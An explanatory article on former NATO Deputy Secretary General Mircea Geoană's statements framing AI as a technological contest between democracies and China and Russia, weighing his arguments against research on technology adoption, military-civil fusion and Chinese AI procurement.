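# Mircea Geoană on technological competition with China and Russia over AI

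## Geoană's role at NATO and his record on technology

Mircea Geoană is a Romanian diplomat and politician who was Deputy Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, from October 2019 to September 2024. He was also the alliance's lead official on innovation. In speeches, interviews and articles, he presented artificial intelligence (AI) as part of a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, chiefly China and Russia. He argued that NATO had to stay ahead in technology without giving up its values. In these statements he was partly expressing his own firm convictions and partly passing on what some thirty governments had agreed, so readers need to distinguish between the two.

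### Career

Geoană trained as an engineer in Bucharest and, after the fall of communism, studied at the École nationale d'administration in Paris, the French school for senior civil servants. He became Romania's ambassador to the United States in 1996, aged 37. He was foreign minister from 2000 to 2004 and president of the Romanian Senate from 2008 to 2011, according to NATO's official biography, *Mircea Geoană*. He led the Social Democratic Party for five years and narrowly lost the 2009 presidential election, with 49.6% of the vote according to Aspen Institute Romania's *Mircea Geoană*.

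Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, announced Geoană's appointment as Deputy Secretary General in July 2019. The News International reported that no official from the former Soviet bloc had risen so high in the alliance before, but described the deputy's role as less prominent and influential than the Secretary General's. Geoană often brought up his origins. He was 31 when Romania's communist regime fell, so he spoke about authoritarian government from experience.

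His term began on 17 October 2019. Stoltenberg extended it to October 2023, according to Emerging Europe, and Geoană stayed almost a year longer. He gave notice on 3 September 2024 and left on 10 September (NATO, 2024). He left to run in Romania's presidential election that November, according to RFE/RL's *Geoana Exits NATO Post To Run For Romanian Presidency*.

Geoană ran for president of Romania as an independent (Robert Schuman Foundation, 2024) and finished sixth in the first round on 24 November 2024, with 6.32% of the vote in the final results (Romania Insider, 2024). The Constitutional Court annulled the round on 6 December, days after allegations that Russia had run a coordinated online campaign for the far-right outsider who won it (Los Angeles Times, *Romania's top court annuls first round of presidential vote*, 2024).

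He has stayed in public life since, as president of Aspen Institute Romania, the policy institute he founded. Biggs (2025) published an interview with him in April 2025 on private-sector innovation in defence. He also sits on the board of the group developing a Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, a multilateral lender for the defence industry. He says he initiated the project while at NATO, and in June 2026 he announced that Romania would be a founding member (Tanasescu and Zaharia, 2026, *Romania joins as founding member of New Defence, Security and Resilience Bank*). So he still has a stake in the defence innovation policies he promoted in office. In a Romanian television interview in November 2026, Antena 3 CNN's *E un început de nouă ordine mondială, dar nu doar în 3* (2026), he rejected the idea that the summit of the American, Russian and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen was a second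 Yalta, the 1945 conference at which the victorious powers settled the shape of postwar Europe.

### What he could do in the post

As Stoltenberg's deputy, Geoană ran NATO's human resources, led its adaptation to cyber threats and at times chaired the North Atlantic Council, where member states take political decisions. In his *Speech* (2023) to Virginia Tech graduates, Geoană recalled that Stoltenberg had called him in when he started in 2019 and asked him to be "the champion of innovation in NATO". Geoană guessed that his engineering degree had something to do with it.

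Formally, this assignment meant chairing NATO's Innovation Board, which had less power than its name suggests. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, the alliance's overview of its work in the field, lists the Board among the internal structures and describes its task as keeping innovation activities coherent across NATO's many bodies. In his *Speech* (2020) to HumanAIze, an online forum on AI, Geoană similarly said that the Board coordinated work across the organisation and brought in outsiders to challenge established procedures. In September 2020, for example, an advisory group of 12 experts from companies and universities gave the Board recommendations on which technologies NATO should pursue.

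The Board could not commit the members to anything. NATO takes its decisions by consensus, without a vote, so a single government can block a text. Ministers or heads of state and government adopt texts at their meetings. Leaders agreed the alliance's first roadmap on new technologies in December 2019. Defence ministers endorsed a strategy for carrying it out in February 2021 and an AI strategy that October. Members could still choose not to take part in something the alliance had agreed to set up. Only 17 at first signed up to develop the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund for start-ups.

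Geoană could coordinate, persuade, do preparatory work and speak publicly. When he left, NATO (2024) credited him with having "contributed to" the creation of the fund and of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for start-ups. This farewell tribute is naturally generous, but "contributed to" seems about right for what someone in his position could do.

### Agreed language and his own emphasis

Geoană is most clearly using agreed language in a speech when he cites a decision that a reader can look up by body and date. In his *Opening remarks* (2021) to the cybersecurity forum CYBERSEC Brussels, he said that leaders adopted a technology roadmap in London in December 2019 and that defence ministers had agreed a strategy for it "last month". Both decisions match NATO's own chronology. Direct quotation is an equally reliable sign. In an article for Aspen Institute Romania, Geoană (2023) quoted a passage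 from the 2022 Strategic Concept, the document in which the members define the alliance's purpose and the threats to it.

Geoană usually speaks in the first person singular when the emphasis is his own. He told HumanAIze that he "strongly believe[s]" that open societies are better at innovation than closed ones, citing his years under communism. In his *Remarks* (2020) at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, he said he was "convinced" that the democracies would prevail. Neither statement needed government approval. His warning of a new "Sputnik moment", a sudden discovery that a rival has moved ahead, was also his own, and he cited no decision to support it.

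Geoană's use of "we" can make it hard to tell NATO's position from his own. When he said in June 2021 that "we agreed last week" to launch DIANA, he meant the leaders at that month's Brussels summit, who had agreed to do so. At CYBERSEC, though, he introduced his case for technology cooperation with "I'm convinced, and we are convinced", presenting a personal view as an institutional one.

At least once, Geoană announced a NATO decision before the members had made it. In his *Remarks* (2021) to business students at the University of Chicago on 21 June 2021, he described "our recent AI strategy" as the first from any international organisation and said NATO had decided how AI would and would not be used in combat. Defence ministers did not endorse an AI strategy until October. He gave the right date in his *Speech* (2021) to GoTech World, a Romanian technology conference, in November, when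 he said ministers had agreed NATO's "first-ever" AI strategy the month before. In June he may have been referring to a draft, or to the broader technology strategy from February. Either way, his saying that NATO has decided something does not prove that its members have agreed to it.

Geoană's repetition of a warning also proves little. At the Warsaw Security Forum in November 2020, in remarks published by NATO (2020), he warned that China and Russia did not share the West's values and were developing everything from hypersonic missiles to AI. He used almost the same words in another speech on NATO's website, but named the two countries in the opposite order. The passage looks like stock speech material rather than a text that thirty governments negotiated.

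Geoană told the Chicago students that NATO's most important document is the 1949 Washington Treaty, followed by the Strategic Concept. The Concept in force at that time dated from 2010, and he pointed out that it did not mention China and that the members had then regarded Russia as a potential strategic partner. For more than half his term, he was therefore describing China as a technological rival without support from the Concept. The members replaced it in June 2022 with one in which they agreed that emerging technologies were becoming "key arenas of global competition", which is close to what he had been saying since 2020. This does not show that he caused the change, since the governments had plenty of other reasons to make it. But a statement that was mostly his own view in 2020 could be close to official doctrine by 2023.

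### The seven technologies and the 90% figure

"Emerging and disruptive technologies" is NATO's term for new technologies that could change security, whether by altering how armed forces fight or by exposing societies to new kinds of attack. The roadmap of December 2019 covered seven:

- data
- artificial intelligence
- autonomy, meaning systems that operate with little or no human control
- quantum technologies
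- biotechnology and human enhancement
- hypersonic technologies, chiefly missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound
- space

Geoană told CYBERSEC that the list was deliberately limited to the technologies with the greatest impact in the shortest term. In February 2022 ministers added novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. A year later they added next-generation communications networks and dropped data on the grounds that it had become part of everything else, which left nine technologies. In his speeches, Geoană often mentioned cyber warfare or robotics alongside items from the official list. In his *Opening remarks* (2021) to the European Parliament's special committee on AI, he called AI the most pervasive of the original seven technologies and "the priority for our Alliance".

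Many of these technologies are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Geoană's favourite example was the Xbox game controller, which the US Navy adopted for submarine periscopes after officers complained that the existing controls were clumsy. The Xbox controllers were far cheaper and cut training time from hours to minutes.

The example supports a claim he repeats in his speeches, that governments used to lead in militarily useful technology and private companies now do. In Chicago in 2021, he said that the private sector produced 90% of the technologies that are "also dual-use". At Virginia Tech in 2023, he said that governments produced 90% of the technology used for defence and security in the 1950s and 1960s, and that companies now produce 90% and governments 10%. He gave no source on either occasion.

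The figures have no obvious source, and their exact reversal from 90–10 to 10–90 sounds more like rhetoric than a statistic. To "produce" a technology could mean to invent it, fund the research or manufacture it, and the shares would differ greatly depending on the meaning, partly because governments pay companies to do research. The 2021 version covers only dual-use technology, which excludes nuclear warheads and anything else without a civilian market, so a high private share is almost guaranteed. The 2023 version seems to cover all technology used for defence.

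Geoană's argument doesn't depend much on the 90% figure, which is best read as "most". In March 2021 he made the same point without a number, saying that governments largely drove nuclear technology, GPS and the early internet, while companies and start-ups mostly lead in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. That description is reasonable, and it is enough to support his argument that NATO had to work with the private sector.

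### Main statements, 2020 to 2024

Geoană discussed AI, China and Russia in his speeches from his first months at NATO. In early 2020 he linked AI to China but spoke of Russia mainly as a military aggressor. By that November he was naming both countries as rivals in AI, and he continued to do so through 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he again distinguished between them, describing China as the technological competitor and Russia as the immediate threat.

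- 7 February 2020: Geoană at the Hudson Institute, his first public remarks in Washington as deputy. He names AI, China and Russia, but does not connect Russia with AI.
- 28 September 2020: Geoană at HumanAIze. AI is the main subject, and the rivals are "authoritarian regimes" without names. He also spoke at CYBERSEC Global that day.
- 28 October 2020: an Atlantic Council discussion on AI cooperation between Europe and North America, summarised in NATO's *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence will boost security and prosperity* (2020).
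- 18 November 2020: the Warsaw Security Forum, in the remarks from NATO. China, Russia and AI now share a sentence.
- 4 March 2021: Geoană before the European Parliament's AI committee, on Russia and China as developers of AI.
- 18 March 2021: Geoană at CYBERSEC Brussels, on all seven technologies and both countries.
- 21 June 2021: Geoană at the University of Chicago, a week after the Brussels summit.
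- 13 July 2021: a panel at the technology summit of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in NATO's *Deputy Secretary General* (2021). The subject is international cooperation on AI.
- 11 November 2021: Geoană at GoTech World, with China and Russia "racing" to develop AI and other technologies.
- 4 November 2022: GoTech World again, a date confirmed by NATO (2022). In the NATO transcript AI goes with China, and Russia comes up only over the invasion of Ukraine.
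- 14 May 2023: Geoană at Virginia Tech. China is a "formidable competitor" and Russia a threat; he mentions algorithms but not AI by name.
- 27 November 2023: a conference in Brussels on responsible innovation in defence, in SDQuébec's *Deputy Secretary General reiterates NATO's commitment to responsible innovation* (2023).
- 24–25 April 2024: visits to MIT, Harvard and Purdue University. The notice from NATO (2024) concerns the use of AI and biotechnology by "our adversaries", whom it leaves unnamed.

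## The argument that democracies and authoritarian states compete over technology

Geoană seldom argued his case at length. He made it a sentence or two at a time, often on the way to an announcement about DIANA or the NATO Innovation Fund. At the Hudson Institute in February 2020, Geoană spoke of an "epochal fight" over how to organise human societies, between people who believe in democracy and free markets and people who think dictatorships govern more efficiently. He came to see technology as one of the main fronts in that fight. His statements add up to an argument with four premises:

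1. Whoever leads in technology comes to lead militarily and politically. Geoană told HumanAIze in September 2020 that NATO owed seven decades of military superiority to its ability to innovate. Speaking by video to University of Chicago business students in June 2021, Geoană turned this into a law of history: those with the technological edge eventually get "the political and military edge" too.
2. China and Russia want that lead. Geoană named both in November 2020, at an online event leading up to the Warsaw Security Forum. In September 2021, Geoană (2021) told a Bulgarian conference on AI and cybersecurity that authoritarian regimes were "aggressively vying for technological dominance".
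3. If they gained it, people in the democracies could lose their freedom. In his *Keynote speech* (2022) at NATO Edge, a technology conference held that October, Geoană said that "our very freedom would be at stake" if authoritarian ideals prevailed.
4. Open societies innovate better, so the democracies can stay ahead if they work together. He said so at the Hudson Institute, and in March 2023 he told an audience at Imperial College London that there was "a direct link between freedom and innovation", according to Swinscow-Hall, in *NATO Deputy Secretary General discusses global security in ISST annual lecture*.

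In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Vladimir Putin said the same year that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but no Russian developer is near the front of the field. Geoană often names the two countries together, which makes Russia look like more of a technological rival than it is.

### Does a lead in technology bring power?

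Geoană's claim is plausible as a tendency, but it does not always hold. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, eight weeks after he spoke to the Chicago students, although NATO and its partners had had far better technology for twenty years. Geoană did say "eventually", which makes the claim harder to refute, but mainly because it sets no time limit.

Geoană improved on this argument in the same session. An Italian naval officer asked how NATO would master technologies that might give a huge advantage to whoever developed them first. Geoană replied that innovating was not NATO's job as an organisation. He said it was in "a race for adoption", in which armed forces had to take up good technology that, for the most part, private companies had already developed. In an undated statement from his time at NATO, he again described "a real technology adoption race".

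A country can be good at inventing technologies and poor at putting them to wide use, or the reverse. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that adoption matters more. He looked at three industrial revolutions and found that the decisive factor was how widely a country spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, through its economy, whereas many scholars had assumed that a state rises by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

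If Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than developing it first, Geoană's plans for spreading technology within NATO look better than his talk of a "Sputnik moment", which is about being first. At the Bulgarian conference, Geoană said that NATO had to keep its members able to work and fight together whatever their GDP or innovation ranking, and that DIANA should help those without rich universities or deep capital markets.

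Ding's book is mainly about economic power. He and Allan Dafoe extended the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), where they argue from the history of electricity that general-purpose technologies change militaries over decades and favour countries with a broad industrial base. The main question is whether AI will change militaries as slowly as electricity did. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in invention could grow before rivals catch up, and being first would then matter a great deal. Geoană did not make this argument, though it would have supported his case.

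### What the democracies would lose

At NATO Edge, Geoană warned of authoritarian ideals prevailing, citing China's spending on AI and its aim of dominating the near future. He did not explain how leading in AI would spread China's politics. A country can lead in a technology without exporting its political system. Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels and electric-car batteries, and the democracies that buy them have not become authoritarian.

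Geoană suggested two links between political systems and competition over technology. At HumanAIze, he said that authoritarian regimes were using AI and other technologies to destabilise and manipulate free societies. In his article *Towards A Stable And Peaceful European Security Order*, published after the 2022 Madrid summit, he wrote that Russia and China promote authoritarian models of global governance to get standards and rules that suit their own technologies.

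The worry about rules depends on who leads in technology, since the biggest suppliers have the most say over technical standards, but the worry about manipulation mostly does not. Russia, Geoană's usual example of a state that interferes in other countries' elections, is well behind the technological frontier. NATO could therefore keep its edge in every technology on its list and still face this kind of manipulation.

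Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador to Washington, raised a related doubt on a panel with Geoană in July 2021, at the technology summit of the US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on keeping America's lead. According to the transcript, published as Geoană's *Remarks* (2021), Lambrinidis, who had lived under the Greek dictatorship as a child, agreed that democracies should set the standards for AI. But he said that not every division in his own democracy existed "because some Chinese or some Russian is disinforming me", and that some came from neglect at home.

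### Freedom and innovation

Geoană draws mainly on his own life to argue that open societies innovate better. "I know what I am talking about," he told HumanAIze, after mentioning that he had spent almost half his life under communist oppression. At NATO Edge, he listed what the alternative to an open society had meant in Romania: "Fear, repression, stagnation, loss of human dignity." Nicolae Ceaușescu's government made people register their typewriters with the police, and a software industry would probably have struggled to grow under such controls.

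This is good evidence about communist Romania but weaker evidence about China, because Romania combined dictatorship with a centrally planned economy, and either could have caused the stagnation. China has kept one-party rule but has private technology companies, venture capital and fierce competition between firms. Geoană acknowledged at the Hudson Institute that China's growth had lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

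Some broader evidence supports his view. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and colleagues (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over 25 years. But growth is not the same as innovation, and an average over many countries may be a poor guide to one as unusual as China.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues used data from China to study whether AI helps an autocracy stay in control, and whether the autocracy in turn helps AI companies innovate. They focused on facial recognition, which police can use to identify protesters, and combined three kinds of data: 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports; almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019; and records of the software that Chinese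 AI firms produced.

Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area. That alone could be a coincidence, since growing cities might have both more protests and bigger police budgets. So the researchers also used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but has no obvious connection with police budgets. Weather that would normally bring protesters out led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in the technology than elsewhere, which suggests that the technology helped limit unrest.

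The firms that won contracts also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the following two years. Some of it was for commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export. One likely reason for these gains is that a company working for the police gets huge amounts of video on which to train its systems, and can reuse what it learns in other products. Beraja and colleagues found no detectable harm to firms without contracts.

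This counts against a "direct link" between freedom and innovation, because here the demand for repression led to innovation, which then made repression easier. But facial recognition is close to the best case for innovation in an autocracy, since the police are natural customers for it. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality. And Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese firms with one another, not with firms in democracies. Geoană could therefore accept all their findings and still hold that open societies do better overall, though not that repression always stifles technology.

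### The "Sputnik moment"

At HumanAIze, Geoană warned that the political West, his term for the democracies on both sides of the Atlantic and sometimes their Asian partners, might be close to a new "Sputnik moment" in which non-Western powers overtook it. A few minutes later he said that free societies were far better at innovation. That claim is hard to reconcile with his warning that unfree rivals might overtake them, especially since a closed society, the Soviet Union, launched the original Sputnik.

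Geoană said at the Hudson Institute that open societies would "in the end" be more creative. That wording allows for a dictatorship that puts its best engineers on one project and wins that contest, as the Soviet Union did in 1957, but still loses over forty years. His best reply came at the US commission's summit, where he said that adversaries could not overtake the democracies "if – and only if – we step up our game", and that the democracies also had to recognise their own weaknesses and cooperate. On this view, freedom gives a country the potential to lead, but governments can waste that potential.

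That removes the contradiction but makes the argument difficult to disprove. Geoană can credit openness if the democracies stay ahead and blame a lack of effort if they fall behind, and he never said how much effort would be enough. The first Sputnik scare is also a mixed precedent. It led the United States to create NASA and spend heavily on science education, but it also fed fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the Americans were in fact ahead.

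The nearest thing to a Sputnik moment in AI came in January 2025, after Geoană had left NATO, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of the time on many tests, and the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". People learned that the American lead was smaller than they had thought, though it still existed.

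American models still led in late 2026. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked three American models highest overall: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best models that anyone could download and run were Chinese, and were some months behind.

The gap in computing power looks wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of the American site's capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The comparison covers only two sites, but it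 shows how hard it is for China to build at the largest scale.

CEPA's *On Tech, the West Drifts Apart While China Sprints Ahead*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, is much more pessimistic. It puts China ahead in 57 of 64 critical technology categories, including open-source AI, but accepts that the United States still leads overall. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reached the same count in 2024 by comparing countries' output of highly cited research papers. The count is limited evidence about the adoption race that Geoană said NATO was in, because research papers are a fair guide to future inventions but a poor one to what armies and companies use now.

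China has not overtaken the democracies in AI, six years after Geoană warned that it might. His warning is still reasonable, because the lead is only a matter of months. The lead is also American, which matters because his argument depends on the democracies staying united.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is itself dangerous. Developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to skimp on safety. Governments that believe it have a reason to treat each other's researchers as a threat and avoid talks that might make everyone safer. The language alone could cause some of this harm, even if nobody was racing before. If somebody won, a great deal of power could also end up in few hands.

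Geoană used this language freely, but he denied that NATO wanted a new Cold War. When a student at the Chicago event asked whether NATO was setting an agenda of competition when the world needed more cooperation, he answered that there was "absolutely no interest, no desire and no propensity in NATO" for a new Cold War with China, Russia or anyone else. He said competition between nations was natural and should exist alongside cooperation on climate change and on common rules for areas such as cyberspace and space. He wanted China to be more open about how it intended to use its power, and to take part in arms control. At the Hudson Institute the year before, he had also called for codes of conduct on the military use of new technologies, though he pointed out that inspectors cannot count algorithms the way they count warheads.

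The position is coherent and more than politeness, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits during their own rivalry. But it answers a charge about intentions, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were writing about effects. Three weeks after the Chicago event, Geoană told the US commission's summit that the world was in probably the most intense technological race "in centuries" and that NATO had to move "even faster". A Chinese official who read both speeches would have had little reason to believe the more conciliatory one from Chicago.

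In Geoană's defence, China had published its ambitions before he took office, and milder speeches in Brussels would not have changed them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also gave reasons to expect harm but did not measure it. Describing AI development as a race probably makes cooperation harder to win support for, but not impossible. Geoană's calls for speed were frequent, specific and backed by a fund and an accelerator, while his proposals for working with China on AI stayed general.

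### His views since leaving NATO

Geoană distinguished the two camps most sharply in a mid-2024 interview with a student newspaper at King's College London, near the end of his term (Schnecker, *NATO Deputy Secretary General Mircea Geoană Sits Down With Roar News*). He said he now saw "a true alignment" between China and Russia, though many people had expected old rivalries to limit their partnership. He described the two, along with Iran and North Korea, as authoritarian regimes "ganging up" against the order that America and its allies had built. He said other countries had not chosen between the "two rival camps", and he thought the West should offer them better economic deals and preach to them less.

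As a presidential candidate that October, he was still talking about the fate of "free and democratic Europe" (Agerpres, *Geoana at Ukraine Reconstruction Trilateral Forum in Iasi*, 2024). From 2025 he turned to relations between Europe and the United States. According to Biggs's summary of the April 2025 interview, he said that America could not sustain a military strategy on three fronts alone, and warned that the West could fall behind unless it modernised its defences and cooperated more closely. In February 2026 he said that the transatlantic relationship was still essential but needed a new balance (Năstase, *Geoana*, 2026).

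He was blunter at NATO's Ankara summit in July. He told Crangasu (2026), in *EXCLUSIV Mircea Geoană, pentru Cotidianul, despre NATO 3.0, întâlnirea Trump-Zelenski*, that Europe could not fully replace America in its own defence because doing so would cost too much and take too long, and because "we don't have the technology". In 2020 he had described the technological edge as belonging to the whole political West. If the Europeans can't supply the technology themselves, their share of that edge depends on American goodwill.

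According to Antipa (2026), in *Trump, Putin și Xi Jinping au început negocierile istorice din China*, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin began talks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 on nuclear arms control and the war in Ukraine, and Trump said that even adversaries needed to talk. The meeting strained Geoană's argument because the leading democracy was negotiating, without the Europeans, with the two states he had described for five years as its rivals.

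Geoană played down the comparison with Yalta that same evening. He told Antena 3 CNN he was not surprised that Putin had nodded when journalists suggested it, because the Soviet Union had been among the victors at Yalta. But in 2026, he said, Russia was militarily vulnerable in Ukraine. He saw the start of a new world order, "but not only in three".

These arguments are about power and bargaining position, whereas in 2020 he had talked about open and closed societies. This doesn't prove he changed his mind, since he was answering questions about a summit and not about how societies innovate. He had moved closer to Lambrinidis on one point, saying that the real danger to Romania was its people's growing discontent, which Russia could exploit before the 2028 elections, and not a military threat.

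## Warnings about China's military-civil fusion and Russia's use of technology

Geoană often spoke of China and Russia as one camp, but his warnings about them differed. In China's case, he worried mainly about the use of advanced technology, much of it civilian, to strengthen the armed forces and the police. He talked about Russia mostly in connection with cyberattacks, disinformation and election interference, and later the war in Ukraine.

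### What military-civil fusion is

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's declared strategy of combining civilian and military research, industry and resources. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee, 2025) describes it as a whole-of-society approach that draws companies and universities into developing technology for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

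Military-civil fusion began before Xi Jinping took power. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms manufacturers to make civilian goods, and Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Deng wanted the defence industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the civilian economy to help the PLA, partly by making private firms compete with the state-owned manufacturers, which have long been inefficient.

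Military-civil fusion is a policy for putting dual-use technology, and the people who develop it, at the service of the armed forces. Technology can be dual-use without such a policy. A small drone is dual-use whoever made it, because it can film a wedding or drop a grenade.

Fusion is harder to distinguish from the way Western defence ministries buy from private firms. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a sceptical paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai pointed out that Chinese scholars use the same term for American practice, and think the United States has achieved more fusion than anyone. The PLA has copied the Pentagon's prize contests and set up a unit in Shenzhen much like the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. NATO's accelerator, DIANA, also exists to bring civilian innovation into defence. The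 main difference is that an American company that would rather not take part can go to court or to the newspapers, while a Chinese one has little protection if the Communist Party really wants its technology.

The leaders of all 30 NATO members formally addressed China's military ambitions for the first time in the *Brussels Summit Communique* (2021), issued on 14 June, according to Axios' *NATO leaders take strongest position yet on threat from China* (2021). They described China's ambitions and behaviour as a "systemic challenge" and criticised Beijing for being "opaque" in carrying out its "publicly declared military-civil fusion strategy" (quoted in Dominguez, *NATO refers to China's behaviour as a 'systemic challenge'*). So their complaint was about secrecy rather than the military use of civilian technology. Objecting to such use would have been awkward in a communiqué that also launched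 DIANA.

The leaders also avoided calling China a rival or an adversary. Even the state-owned China Daily, reporting Beijing's rejection of the charge, acknowledged that they had used much harsher words about Russia (Chen, 2021, *NATO chiefs put Beijing in firing line*).

Geoană does not seem to have used the phrase "military-civil fusion", so it should be credited to the communiqué. But he wrote and spoke about the strategy's aims.

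### Geoană's fullest statement

Soon after the summit, Geoană (2021) set out his view of China in *NATO Gearing Up to Keep the Edge*, a foreword for *The Three Swords*, the magazine of a NATO training centre in Norway. He wrote that Xi wanted China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and application by 2030, and to have the world's most technologically advanced armed forces by 2050. He added that China was "rapidly integrating" AI, robotics and hypersonic technology into its military, and that its ambitions were "not rhetorical" given its recent progress.

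The 2030 goal matches the Chinese government's 2017 plan. The 2050 goal slightly exaggerates the official aim of a "world-class" military, which need not be the most advanced of all. But few doubt that Beijing wants to match or surpass the United States.

Geoană also wrote that Russia and China were misusing new technologies "to monitor and control their own citizens" and to gain influence abroad. He gave no examples, but the evidence of such surveillance in China is strong. According to McFaul and colleagues, the company iFlytek helped develop China's first mass system for recognising and monitoring voices, and played a key role in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

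Geoană does not mention private companies in his passage on China. He brings them up only later, in his usual argument for working with the private sector. If companies often lead in technology in the West, they presumably do in China too, and military-civil fusion is Beijing's answer to the same problem.

### Investors NATO does not trust

Geoană also worried about Western technology leaking out. In June 2021 he told Chicago business students that a start-up short of money "might, God forbid, get investment" from people NATO was not happy with, who were sometimes well disguised. He wanted start-ups to have "trusted capital". He said NATO would create the conditions for this capital rather than provide it, and was looking into "trusted databases". He did not name China here, but earlier in the session he had said it was investing massively in strategic infrastructure across Europe.

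In *Military-civil fusion is a key Chinese strategy with long-term implications*, an interview published by Descamps (2025), Stockholm researcher Yifei Zhu gave a reason to take this warning seriously. He said Chinese civilian bodies acquire foreign civilian technology, then work with the military to adapt it. This gets around Western restrictions, which mostly target military buyers. On his account, an investor with no military links could still be helping the PLA.

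CNAS warned against treating all such cases as fusion. Many legal and illegal technology transfers involve nobody openly connected to the strategy, and stopping them takes different measures. This doesn't weaken Geoană's case for checking investors, which would make sense even if fusion failed completely. By April 2024 he was also urging NATO members not to depend on adversaries for technology, raw materials or energy, according to NATO (2024).

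### A question from an employee of a Chinese AI company

Near the end of the Chicago session, a student said she worked for the largest AI company in China, which she did not name. She said its "number one rule" was not to work with the military, and she asked exactly what threat Chinese AI posed to NATO.

Geoană replied that NATO did not see AI as a purely military issue. He said most of its uses were economic and social, but states could also use it for mass surveillance and policing, and armed forces could use it for command and control. He said products made "only for commercial civilian purposes" sometimes end up in defence and security, but he was not implying that a leading AI company had to work with the military. He added that Chinese society was organised a little differently from democratic societies, and that he meant no offence by saying so.

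He was right about civilian products, and his point answers what she said about her employer. A company that turns down every military contract still can't control what other people do with its technology, especially if it publishes that technology. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, although Meta's terms forbade military use. But AI companies everywhere have this problem, and she had asked about China.

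He also never said what the threat to NATO was. Mass surveillance in China is serious for the people who live there, but it doesn't by itself endanger anyone in Europe or North America. He could have asked her whether her company could keep its rule if the party wanted it dropped. NATO's leaders had named military-civil fusion exactly a week before, and he had discussed their language on China with another student earlier in the session. Perhaps he was sparing her, since she had to go on working there.

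Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, vice president and secretary of state in Donald Trump's first term, both claimed that Chinese law obliges companies to share their technology with the military. CNAS found no such law, and a bill to promote military-civil fusion had made little progress. Several security laws impose duties on companies, but their terms are too vague to make fusion compulsory. The biggest companies also have business abroad to protect, and at the time companies with foreign investors could not get the licences needed to take part fully.

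Companies sometimes resist official demands as well. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it hesitated and then handed over the data on paper, which made the data much harder to use. So it is quite believable that her company had such a rule and kept to it.

But CNAS also said that the party does not need a law to get a particular technology from a particular company. Outsiders also cannot easily check a company's assurances. Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies, set up a joint laboratory with a state-owned defence electronics group, and the two reportedly worked on AI for military command and control. Even if her company was sincere about its rule, the rule could last only as long as the party allowed it.

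### How much civilian firms supply the PLA

The best public evidence on this comes from McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

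| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total value, where published | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but the state-owned enterprises earned well over twice as much. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with links to the defence sector. The PLA buys AI from many small private companies, but most of the money still goes to its traditional suppliers.

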